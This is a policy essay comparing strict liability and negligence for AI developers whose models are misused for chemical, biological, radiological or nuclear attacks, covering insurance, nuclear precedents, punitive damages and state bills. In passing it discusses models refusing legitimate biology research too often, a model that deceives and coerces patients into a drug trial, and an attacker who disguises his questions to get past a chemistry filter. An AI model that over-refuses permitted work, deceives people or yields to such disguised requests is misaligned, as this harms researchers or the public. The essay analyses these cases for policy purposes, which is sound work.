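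Ramakrishnan is right that courts can treat a release as negligent, but his examples are models that steal someone's property or urge a child to die, and he is much readier to let judges dismiss claims about misuse. The Restatement commentary he cites also lets a judge rule that a company had no duty when the plaintiff objects to its making the product at all. In the station case, the careful developer released a model and filters much like its competitors'. A judge who saw this as ordinary business might never let a jury consider whether the release was worth the danger. For CBRN misuse, then, strict liability would probably make developers think harder than negligence would about whom to give a dangerous ability, though the gap between the two rules is smaller than Weil's manuscript implies.

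### Inventing better safeguards

Weil also argues that only strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to go beyond established safety practice. Under negligence, a company that already follows best practice owes no damages, so it saves nothing by building a better filter. Under strict liability, it would avoid paying damages for each attack the filter prevented. This matters for CBRN weapons because even the best current filters miss some requests, and the most useful safeguard may be one that nobody has built.

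Negligence does push companies to adopt better safeguards to some extent. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil explained that following the industry standard does not prove reasonable care. Once someone has shown that a safeguard works at a reasonable cost, a whole industry can be negligent for not using it. The interviewer suggested that a philanthropist could found start-ups just to demonstrate good safety practices. Weil doubted that this alone would create an industry standard, but thought a credible demonstration would make it much easier to hold other companies liable.

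Some critics of strict liability share the worry about dangerous AI but would rather have legislators set very high duties of care. They point out that American courts have worked out standards for highly technical matters such as chainsaw safety, which is a good answer to the claim that judges cannot understand AI. But a duty of care can only require precautions that somebody has already thought of, so it gives companies less reason than strict liability does to look for new ones.

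Strict liability will not make a developer more careful if an indemnification clause lets it pass the cost of damages to a smaller firm. Much of the pressure to reduce the danger would then fall on a company that, as the Future of Life Institute points out, has little ability to test or repair the underlying model.

### Benefits that the developer is not paid for

In the chemistry example, suppose that opening the service would also bring the public $60 million a year in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as students learning faster and a small manufacturer finding a safer solvent. Opening the service would then do $40 million more good than harm each year. Under strict liability, the developer would still keep it closed, because it would collect only $30 million and pay for all of the harm.

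Ramakrishnan illustrates his main objection to strict liability with a coding beginner who learns from an AI model and goes on to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Thousands of honest pupils and their employers also benefit from the lessons, but the developer receives only the subscription fees. If it must also pay for the theft, it has a reason to teach everyone less well. It might even give up a consumer chatbot for equally profitable work for businesses, because members of the public bring more risk of a lawsuit.

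He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. The maker of a system that only reads X-rays can list most of the ways someone might misuse it. Nobody can do that for a model that answers questions on any subject, so its risks are harder to prevent and insure. A rule limited to CBRN weapons avoids much of this difficulty, because the developer knows what kind of harm to look for, even if it can't foresee every way someone might ask for help.

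The objection has little force against help that is useful only for weapons. It is stronger for questions that both vaccine researchers and attackers ask, such as why a virus culture has died, which medical laboratories routinely need to work out. The researcher pays the developer a fee, but future patients pay it nothing, and they cannot sue if the model refuses to help and the vaccine arrives a year late. A strictly liable developer is therefore responsible for all the harm that results when it helps an attacker, but bears very little of the harm to patients when it refuses to help a researcher. It is likely to refuse too often in biology, even if it is very good at telling researchers from attackers.

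Some developers' models already refuse many requests. Anthropic's public Fable model blocks most biology research tasks, although no statute makes the company strictly liable for CBRN attacks. Strict liability might therefore cause fewer extra refusals there than in fields where models now answer freely. Giving vetted users access also reduces the amount of legitimate work that refusals block, but a large research hospital will pass the checks more easily than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country. Chemistry is harder to limit to vetted users, because farmers, cleaners and factory workers have good reasons to ask about toxic substances, and few of them belong to an institution that could vouch for them.

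CBRN attacks can have a large expected cost for a developer even though they are rare. If an attack that does $100 billion of harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $10 million a year, which might be more than the company earns from biology students.

### Would subsidies solve the problem?

Weil answers that the government should reward good side effects directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause. He would excuse them only if liability reduced the benefits by more than it reduced the risks, and if the government had no more precise way to reward the benefits. Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies. Where developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, he expects them to do so and keep selling the systems.

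Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change what a model will answer. In the chemistry example, a developer given a $100 million research grant would still keep the service closed, because it would receive the grant either way and lose $20 million by opening. Only a payment of more than $20 million that depended on opening the service would change its decision. A government would need such payments for a vast number of abilities and circumstances. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create them soon, and is not sure that one should, given the expertise needed to run them.

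The government could instead wait for a lawsuit and then reimburse developers whose models had done more good than harm. Ramakrishnan says this would amount to a public compensation scheme for people injured by AI, and that making victims win a lawsuit first would be needlessly slow and expensive.

His reply is convincing for a model that helps with everything from email to tax returns, but less so for one used in medical research, where many of the most valuable users work in government-funded laboratories. A health agency could pay a developer to give those laboratories full access to its model and check who uses it. This would not help amateurs or small companies, but it would protect much of the research that strict liability might otherwise discourage.

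Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree less about misuse than their exchange suggests. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Weil said that a developer should clearly be liable if it left out a reasonable safeguard. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, he would ask whether the broader activity, such as training or releasing the model, was good for society, counting the benefits the developer isn't paid for. He thought liability might do more harm than good when a generally useful model makes everyone, including criminals, a little more capable.

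The CBRN proposal is stricter than this, because the commuter would win without any such inquiry. A supporter could say that the legislature would already have weighed the costs and benefits for these weapons when it passed the statute. That argument is reasonable for help specific to weapons, but much less so for a model that taught an attacker ordinary biology, the kind of case where Weil would hesitate.

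### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

A lawsuit cannot take more than a company has, so once the damages would bankrupt it, any further harm costs it nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this problem. Ramakrishnan argues that the problem makes negligence the better rule for the worst disasters. Regulation by insurance is one proposed remedy.

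He imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. With no special precautions, the risk is 2%. The company can choose among three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Its cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
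| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The company's expected cost is the price of the regime plus the chance of disaster multiplied by the $5 billion it could lose. For the basic regime, that is $10 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $60 million. Society's expected cost includes all $200 billion of harm, so for the same regime it is $10 million plus $2 billion. The company will choose the basic regime because it has the lowest expected cost to the company, although the comprehensive one would save society about $1.6 billion on average.

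Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give this company a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime, because each improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. By his own numbers, this is only partly true. If the court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company would prefer it, since it would spend $50 million and owe nothing, compared with an expected loss of $60 million under the basic regime. But a court that weighed costs and risks correctly would require the comprehensive regime. The company would not spend $200 million on that, because its expected loss under the basic regime is at most $60 million, whatever the jury decides. So negligence improves this company's choice only if the court requires less care than it should.

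A richer company has more to lose, and that changes its choice under strict liability:

| Company's assets | Basic regime | Advanced regime | Comprehensive regime | What it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million | Basic |
| $20 billion | $210 million | $150 million | $220 million | Advanced |
| $50 billion | $510 million | $300 million | $250 million | Comprehensive |

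Under strict liability, the company switches to the advanced regime when its assets pass $8 billion and to the comprehensive one when they pass $37.5 billion. It makes the best choice with far less than $200 billion in assets because the comprehensive regime is cheap for the amount of risk it removes. Under a negligence rule that demanded the comprehensive regime, the company would adopt it once its assets passed $30 billion. In this example, negligence with the right standard therefore does better than strict liability only for companies with assets between $30 billion and $37.5 billion.

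Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is harder for supporters of strict liability to answer. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Either disaster would ruin the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care. If the company has $500 billion and the safer release would halve its chance of losing the lawsuit, it should be willing to give up as much as $2.5 billion in profit to choose that release.

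Strict liability therefore still gives a company that a disaster would bankrupt a reason to make the disaster less likely, but not to make it less severe. If a large chemical attack would bankrupt a developer, it has no extra financial reason to guard more closely against its model helping with a contagious disease. That is a serious weakness in a rule about CBRN weapons, since a pandemic is the outcome legislators fear most. It matters much less in the station case, where damages of perhaps $100 million would hurt a large developer without bankrupting it, though they could easily bankrupt a small one. Compulsory insurance, or punitive damages for near misses, might restore some of the missing incentive.

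Ramakrishnan also writes that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyer loses that argument, and Ramakrishnan fears that businesspeople and programmers who care less about the risks would make more of the decisions. The lawyer could still argue that fewer attacks would mean less to pay in damages, which should be persuasive as long as the company could survive paying them.

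He also worries about what a company might do between a disaster and the verdict. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. A negligence rule reduces this temptation, because the company may win its case and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. But any liability large enough to bankrupt a company creates some of the same temptation.

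### Testing models and publishing the results

Companies sometimes have good reason not to find out how dangerous their products are. A bad test result can damage their reputation, and Ramakrishnan explains that the prospect of lawsuits gives them more reason to avoid testing. Records of careful testing help a company show that it took reasonable care, but they can also help a victim prove causation. They can expose the company to punitive damages, too, by showing that it knew of the danger. Carmakers and chemical companies have the same incentive, but regulators can make them test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI.

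Strict liability solves part of this problem. The commuter would no longer need the developer's records to prove carelessness, so the developer would have less reason to avoid creating them. It would also have a stronger reason to look for gaps in its filters, since it would pay for every attack that got through. But evidence of bad behaviour would still lead juries to award more for pain and suffering, and perhaps punitive damages. Because causation would be the main issue still in dispute, evidence about it would become more valuable to victims.

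For CBRN weapons, that evidence includes trials of how much a model helps novices. Victims could win their case with a developer's own study if it found that the model more than doubled a novice's chance of success. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore run only small, inconclusive trials. Shifting the burden of proof on causation to the developer would reverse this incentive, because the developer would need good trials to defend itself.

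Negligence suits can also expose information that companies would prefer to keep private, because victims have to investigate what a developer did. What they find can damage the developer's reputation, and several studies that Ramakrishnan cites found that companies fear this damage more than losing money in court. In the car industry, private lawsuits have helped prompt recalls. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

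A victim who need not prove fault has less reason to look for evidence of a developer's carelessness. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making every victim prove carelessness, partly because it would be unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Victims would also keep looking, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages they receive. Strict liability therefore probably causes some loss of information, but a limited one.

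He doubts that any choice between the two rules will make developers investigate and disclose enough. He suggests several additions that a legislature could make, and most would work alongside either rule:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover the harmful incident and disclose it.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent experts to investigate risks of that kind.
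- After certain catastrophes, its directors and officers would be personally liable if it had not employed such experts.
- The company and its leaders could face penalties if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly made the difference.

The last two would also reduce the insolvency problem, because a director who could lose her own house has a personal reason to be careful even when the company could never pay the full damages.

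### Would a malfunction rule do the job?

Ramakrishnan's preferred reform is the malfunction rule, which would let a jury infer carelessness from what a model did. He suggests that courts could treat a model as malfunctioning if it does something that would be a serious wrong or crime if a person did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its users or by others. The rule would help victims who cannot find an expert to testify. This problem may be common in AI because many specialists used to work for the leading companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

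Requiring the developer to prove that it took reasonable care would preserve some incentive to be careful when a disaster would bankrupt the company. The developer could still escape liability by persuading the jury. When a model encourages a suicide, this rule would give a victim most of what strict liability offers without making the developer pay for answers that looked harmless. Some critics who prefer high duties of care also favour this rule and compare it to the rules for airlines.

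The rule fits misuse much less well. If the man in the station posed as a chemistry student, a human tutor could have given him the same answers without committing a crime. If he used an open-weight model and removed its safeguards himself, it is even harder to say the model malfunctioned.

A test based on expectations of safety might cover the disguised questions, because the public probably expects a chatbot not to help with chemical weapons. But then every filter failure could count as a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a similar problem in products liability, where a product malfunctions if it departs from what its maker evidently intended. Developers define safety goals as outcomes that must not happen, such as letting harmful content through, so any harm that gets past the safeguard departs from the intended result,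 however carefully they designed it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

The tax could even favour a developer that had installed no filter, since its model would not have departed from any stated goal. Ramakrishnan's version is less severe because the developer can still show that it was careful. Strict liability for CBRN harm avoids this problem because the developer would pay for an attack whether or not it had a filter, so adding one could only reduce its expected liability.

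### What earlier expansions of liability did

The critics who prefer high duties of care say they have never heard of a company giving up an activity, especially a profitable one, because it feared strict liability. They accept that strict liability can make companies' products safer, but think clear duties could do the same. If they are right, the argument about activity levels matters little in practice, because developers would release their models under either rule and pay when something went wrong.

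Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, believes liability has stopped many businesses and activities. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes how American judges and scholars expanded product liability in the mid-twentieth century. They hoped to start a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase supporters of AI liability use today. Instead, he argues, vaccine makers went out of business or left the American market, towns removed diving boards from pools, and doctors ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves. He says the evidence on how many lives the expansion saved is mixed, and he considers it a failure.

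His history contradicts the claim that liability never drives companies out of an activity. But it is weaker evidence for choosing between strict liability and negligence, because judges expanded negligence in the same period, and claims against doctors usually depend on proof of carelessness. His examples show that people withdraw useful services when they expect expensive lawsuits of any kind. This supports the worry that developers will refuse too many medical questions, but it also suggests that negligence would not fully prevent such refusals, particularly if developers could not predict what juries would call careless.

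Ball also says that people tend to sue the richest company with a plausible connection to an injury, not the one most to blame. If so, a careful developer might become the main defendant after an attack because a careless chemical supplier had no money. Strict liability that covered only developers would make this more likely and leave the supplier with little reason to check its customers.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether liability alone does much to prevent catastrophes. Managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds instead of spending money to prevent them. Unlike insolvency, this problem can affect a company that could afford the damages. It arises under both strict liability and negligence, though negligence may do slightly better if it gives managers a list of specific precautions to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance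 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds tort law reasonably well suited to some harms but at its weakest in governing the development of frontier models.

For less extreme harms, Ball suggests letting AI companies and their customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. Companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims. He acknowledges that this would probably not cover catastrophic risks by itself. A reader commented on the essay that the arrangement also does little for an injured stranger who never agreed to anything and could not have made the product safer.

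## Who could pay for a catastrophe?

A leading developer could pay the damages from the station attack, but no company could pay those from an engineered pandemic. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, the figure Filan used in his interview with Weil. At that value, an attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, and one that killed a million would cost $10 trillion. Weil replied that tort awards tend to be somewhat lower, largely because they ignore what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Even at half that value, a million deaths would cost $5 trillion, more than any company could pay.

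### What developers and insurers have

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion that a disaster would bankrupt. The richest developers now have far more than that. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the stock market filing quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The company raised about $118 billion before fees, including a $26 billion private sale but excluding the co-founders' own shares.

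Victims could not count on all of this money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. If a disaster bankrupted the company, lenders with collateral would be paid first, and victims would share what was left with its suppliers. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, excluding stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But the share price would collapse after a disaster, and shareholders such as Amazon and Google can lose only what they invested.

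Insurance adds little to what a developer could pay. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, says that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks and had considered insuring itself with investors' money. Self-insurance may make a company set money aside, but it does not bring in anyone else's. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

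I found no published estimate of the insured loss from an AI-assisted CBRN attack. The closest figure is in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. The company has an interest in selling AI insurance, and some people in the industry call such warnings overblown. A developer as rich as Anthropic might survive having to pay that much. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, a tenth of that amount. A university laboratory, which Arnold's recommendation would also cover, could pay almost none of it.

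### How US law insures nuclear reactors

Congress faced a similar gap in the 1950s, when supporters of nuclear power argued that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the operator of each plant must buy as much liability insurance as the private market offers, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, including those whose plants were not involved.

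Each owner pays up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion for one accident. That would cover 1,630 deaths at $10 million each, leaving nothing for injuries or property damage. Victims might also have to wait, because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the pool would take more than six years to pay in full.

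The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The US cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, while supporters say victims get money more reliably and perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

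In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which the act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They cannot argue that they were careful or that a victim was partly to blame, though the victim still has to prove that the radiation caused the injury. Regulators have never declared such an occurrence, and decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify. Insurers still advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

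The scheme also covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage, but not acts of war. The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, similarly excuse the operator if armed conflict, civil war or insurrection directly caused the accident, but contain no exception for terrorism. If terrorists blew up a plant, its operator would have to compensate the neighbours however well it had guarded the site, and could then try to recover the money from the terrorists. These rules are a better precedent for the CBRN proposal than the law on chemical spills, which can excuse a careful company after an outsider's attack.

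The treaties make the operator the only company that victims can sue. A firm that supplied a faulty valve owes them nothing, even if it was careless. Under American law, victims may sue the supplier, but the operator's insurance pays, so the result is much the same. In both systems, victims do not have to work out which of many contractors was at fault, and insurers do not have to cover the same accident several times.

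### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues for applying this approach to the developers of the most capable AI models. They alone would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. A legislature could define these events partly by the type of threat, including CBRN weapons. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what they owed.

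Trout points out that bankruptcy already gives developers the protection from the worst disasters that a liability cap seems to offer. If the cap is well above what a developer owns and insurance covers the difference, victims get more than they would from an uninsured bankrupt company. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less. That figure needs updating because Anthropic may have more than $200 billion after its share sale. If so, a cap at that level would no longer be well above its means and would save it money after the very worst disasters.

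Trout's best argument for compulsory insurance is that the developers who move fastest are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. An optimistic developer will not worry about a lawsuit that might come in ten years, but it must pay a premium this year, and an insurer sets the amount. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer. In the nuclear industry, the insurers' pool sends specialised engineers into plants, and operators run an institute that inspects its members. The institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing warnings he had ignored to the board and the regulator.

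Trout expects AI insurers to do the same, because they would have to pool their money to offer enough cover and would then have no competitors to undercut them. He does not claim that insurers could replace regulators.

Nuclear liability rules fit a misused chatbot less well than a reactor. After a reactor accident, it is clear which plant released the radiation and who runs it. In the station case, investigators must establish which AI model the man used and whether it made a difference. They may also find a study app built by one company on another's model, a chemical supplier that asked no questions, or a stranger who had removed an open model's safeguards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes similar chains across borders, where it is unsettled what a foreign supplier of the underlying model would owe.

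Making the developer the only defendant would spare the commuter some of this work, but it would also free the chemical supplier from liability. A nuclear operator can inspect a valve before installing it and choose another manufacturer, whereas an AI developer has no dealings with the shop that sold the attacker his chemical. Trout's case for exclusive liability also relies on research about increasingly autonomous systems, where users have little control over what happens, but in the station attack a person planned and carried out the harm.

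The nuclear pool would be hard to copy too. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but six frontier developers would each owe $2.5 billion to raise the same amount, and about $33 billion for a $200 billion pool. Sharing the cost would give developers a strong reason to watch one another, though a careful company might resent paying for a reckless one. Foreign developers might never join. If they didn't, the pool would owe nothing to victims of an attacker who used one of their models.

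Nobody knows what the insurance would cost. Nuclear sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million each in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the amount covered. At that rate, $200 billion of cover would cost $440 million a year, which Anthropic could afford. But nuclear insurers can base their prices on decades of inspections and a history of few large claims. AI insurers have no comparable record, so they would probably charge much more, if they offered the cover at all.

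### What insurers exclude now

Commercial policies commonly exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, so the station's owner might have to pay for the decontamination. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. Once an insurer has paid a deductible, the government pays 80% of its remaining losses, until total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Sartain (2025), testifying to a House committee for the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, called this backstop critical, particularly for attacks with these four kinds of weapon.

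The backstop helps only if the underlying policy covers the loss. The backstop's rules include these weapons, but the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* explains that state regulators let insurers exclude them from every type of policy except workers' compensation. A ticket clerk injured in the station would therefore be covered through her employer, and the government might share the insurer's cost. The commuter would have to rely on her health insurance, which the backstop does not support, as Webel (2019) told a Senate committee. The Treasury would also have to certify the attack as terrorism, which it might not do if the man had a private grudge and no political aim.

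Nobody has yet made a claim under the federal terrorism insurance programme, according to a congressman quoted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The programme expires in 2027. The House voted to extend it in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own extension on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to agree on thresholds at that point (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

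Insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. In late 2025 several large insurers asked state regulators for permission to leave it out of standard liability policies. In January 2026 the company that writes much of the industry's standard wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states.

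An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusion, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Marsh, which buys insurance for companies, has said it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. These exclusions matter less to a developer with $100 billion in cash than to the small firm behind a study app, which may not be worth suing without its liability policy.

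Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one large claim. An executive at the broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a popular model. The station attack is a single large loss, but if someone published a way around a model's safeguards and many attackers used it, insurers would face many claims at once. Some industry officials want a government backstop for AI too. Tran asks what would justify spending public money on a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly produce a public good.

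### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil's alternative, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe in lawsuits over smaller harms, when victims can still sue and the company can still pay. Juries would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, if the same conduct could have led to something far worse. This would not raise money for the victims of a catastrophe.

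*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA). S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected when it trained or released the model, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible catastrophe by its probability and adding the results. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total harm from the model for which victims could expect to collect damages.

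The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP for all the injuries in CT.

Suppose the station victims lost $100 million, half of the $200 million of harm that victims of this model could expect to recover. Suppose also that their injuries are related to the catastrophe to an average degree, so that the last fraction is 1, and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The punitive award then depends on how likely the catastrophe was when the developer released the model:

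| Chance of catastrophe at release | Expected uninsurable harm (N) | Punitive damages | Multiple of the victims' loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 billion | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | 5 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $5 million | 0.05 |

Current law would not allow most of this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful developer would pay none. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss, which would probably rule out the first row. Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to drop the recklessness requirement on their own. A state legislature could drop it, and he thought a statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving developers fair warning.

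Estimating the probabilities is another difficulty. The awards in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000, and experts disagree about such probabilities by at least that much. Weil answers that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because a developer plans around the average award. But jurors who have spent weeks hearing about a gas attack may well lean towards high numbers. Weil would have jurors consider only what the developer knew or should have known at release, and would use tests of the model to estimate the likelihood of particular routes to disaster.

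His scheme also works only if smaller accidents happen first, or if developers at least expect them to. Weil accepts that some catastrophes may come without such accidents. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the large risk. He would therefore give heavy weight to the last fraction in the formula.

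For CBRN weapons, that fraction may be small. Weil's main example is a model that deceives and coerces patients into joining a drug trial, which reveals a fault that could be far more dangerous elsewhere. But a man who tricks a chatbot into helping with a chemical attack reveals a gap in its chemistry filter. Closing that gap might do little to stop someone from getting help with a contagious virus, in which case the formula would add little to what the developer owes. The scheme works better if the same trick could be used for both attacks.

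### Rules before release

If nobody can pay for a pandemic, the case for trying to prevent one by regulation is strong. Compulsory tests and licences apply before anyone dies, whether or not the developer could afford the damages. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until such regulation arrives. Weil instead wants liability to play the central role, because it deals directly with the harm that developers impose on others.

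The two approaches are compatible. Weil does not oppose safety rules, provided that the statute explicitly lets victims sue. He told Filan that a licence could depend on insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model might do, and the developer could release the model once an insurer agreed to cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. The insurer would judge the risk more cautiously than the developer, and the regulator would not have to write detailed safety rules.

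For the most worrying models, though, the worst harm might be a pandemic, and no insurer would sell enough cover for that. The regulator would then have to block the release, accept less insurance, or ask the government to carry the rest of the risk. Trout proposes some form of government insurance for strictly uninsurable risks. Taxpayers would then bear the risk of a private company's decision, so the government would still need to examine the model before release.

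## Where do bills and laws draw the line?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the European Union, California, New York or Illinois had enacted a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for CBRN misuse itself. The three states' laws covering these weapons mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Victims still have to seek compensation under ordinary tort law. The EU's new product liability rules come closer to the proposal because victims do not have to prove carelessness, though they do have to prove a defect.

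The table compares these laws with two state bills that did not become law and with the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm. "Victims" here means people killed or seriously injured.

| Text | Which harms | Minimum size | Standard of fault | Who can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, crimes by autonomous models, comparable harms | Mass casualties or, except for CBRN weapons, $500 million in damage | Lack of reasonable care, or breach of listed duties | State attorney general |
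| California SB 53 (enacted in 2025) | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, loss of control | More than 50 victims or $1 billion in property damage | Breach of duties to plan, publish and report | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | CBRN weapons, crimes by autonomous models | 100 victims or $1 billion | Releasing a model at unreasonable risk, or breach of duties to plan and report | State attorney general |
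| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted in 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus failure to arrange audits | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled in 2026) | CBRN weapons, crimes by autonomous models | 100 victims or $1 billion | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published the required documents | Victims, under existing law |
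| ARCH Act (model bill) | Any harm from a frontier model | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or disrupted infrastructure | None | Victims and the state attorney general |
| EU Product Liability Directive (applies from 9 December 2026) | Death, injury, and damage to property or data | None | None, but the product must be defective | Injured individuals |

These similar thresholds have very different effects. In the enacted state laws, they define the disasters a developer has to plan for, so its duties begin before anyone is hurt. In the ARCH Act, the threshold determines whether a victim can recover without proving fault. In SB 3444, it determines whether a victim loses a claim she would otherwise have.

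### From preventing harm to publishing plans

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against these disasters, not just describe them. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) discusses the May 2024 version. Unless a developer could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities, it would have had to protect its model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and follow a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. It could not have trained a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

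Weil praised these duties but thought they were not enough. Under the bill, a developer with the required safeguards would have owed nothing even if its model had helped cause a disaster. He wanted developers to be strictly liable as well, and to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous.

He also objected to how the bill calculated civil penalties. It capped them at 10% of the cost of training, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that cost was $200 million, the first penalty could not exceed $20 million, however many people the violation endangered.

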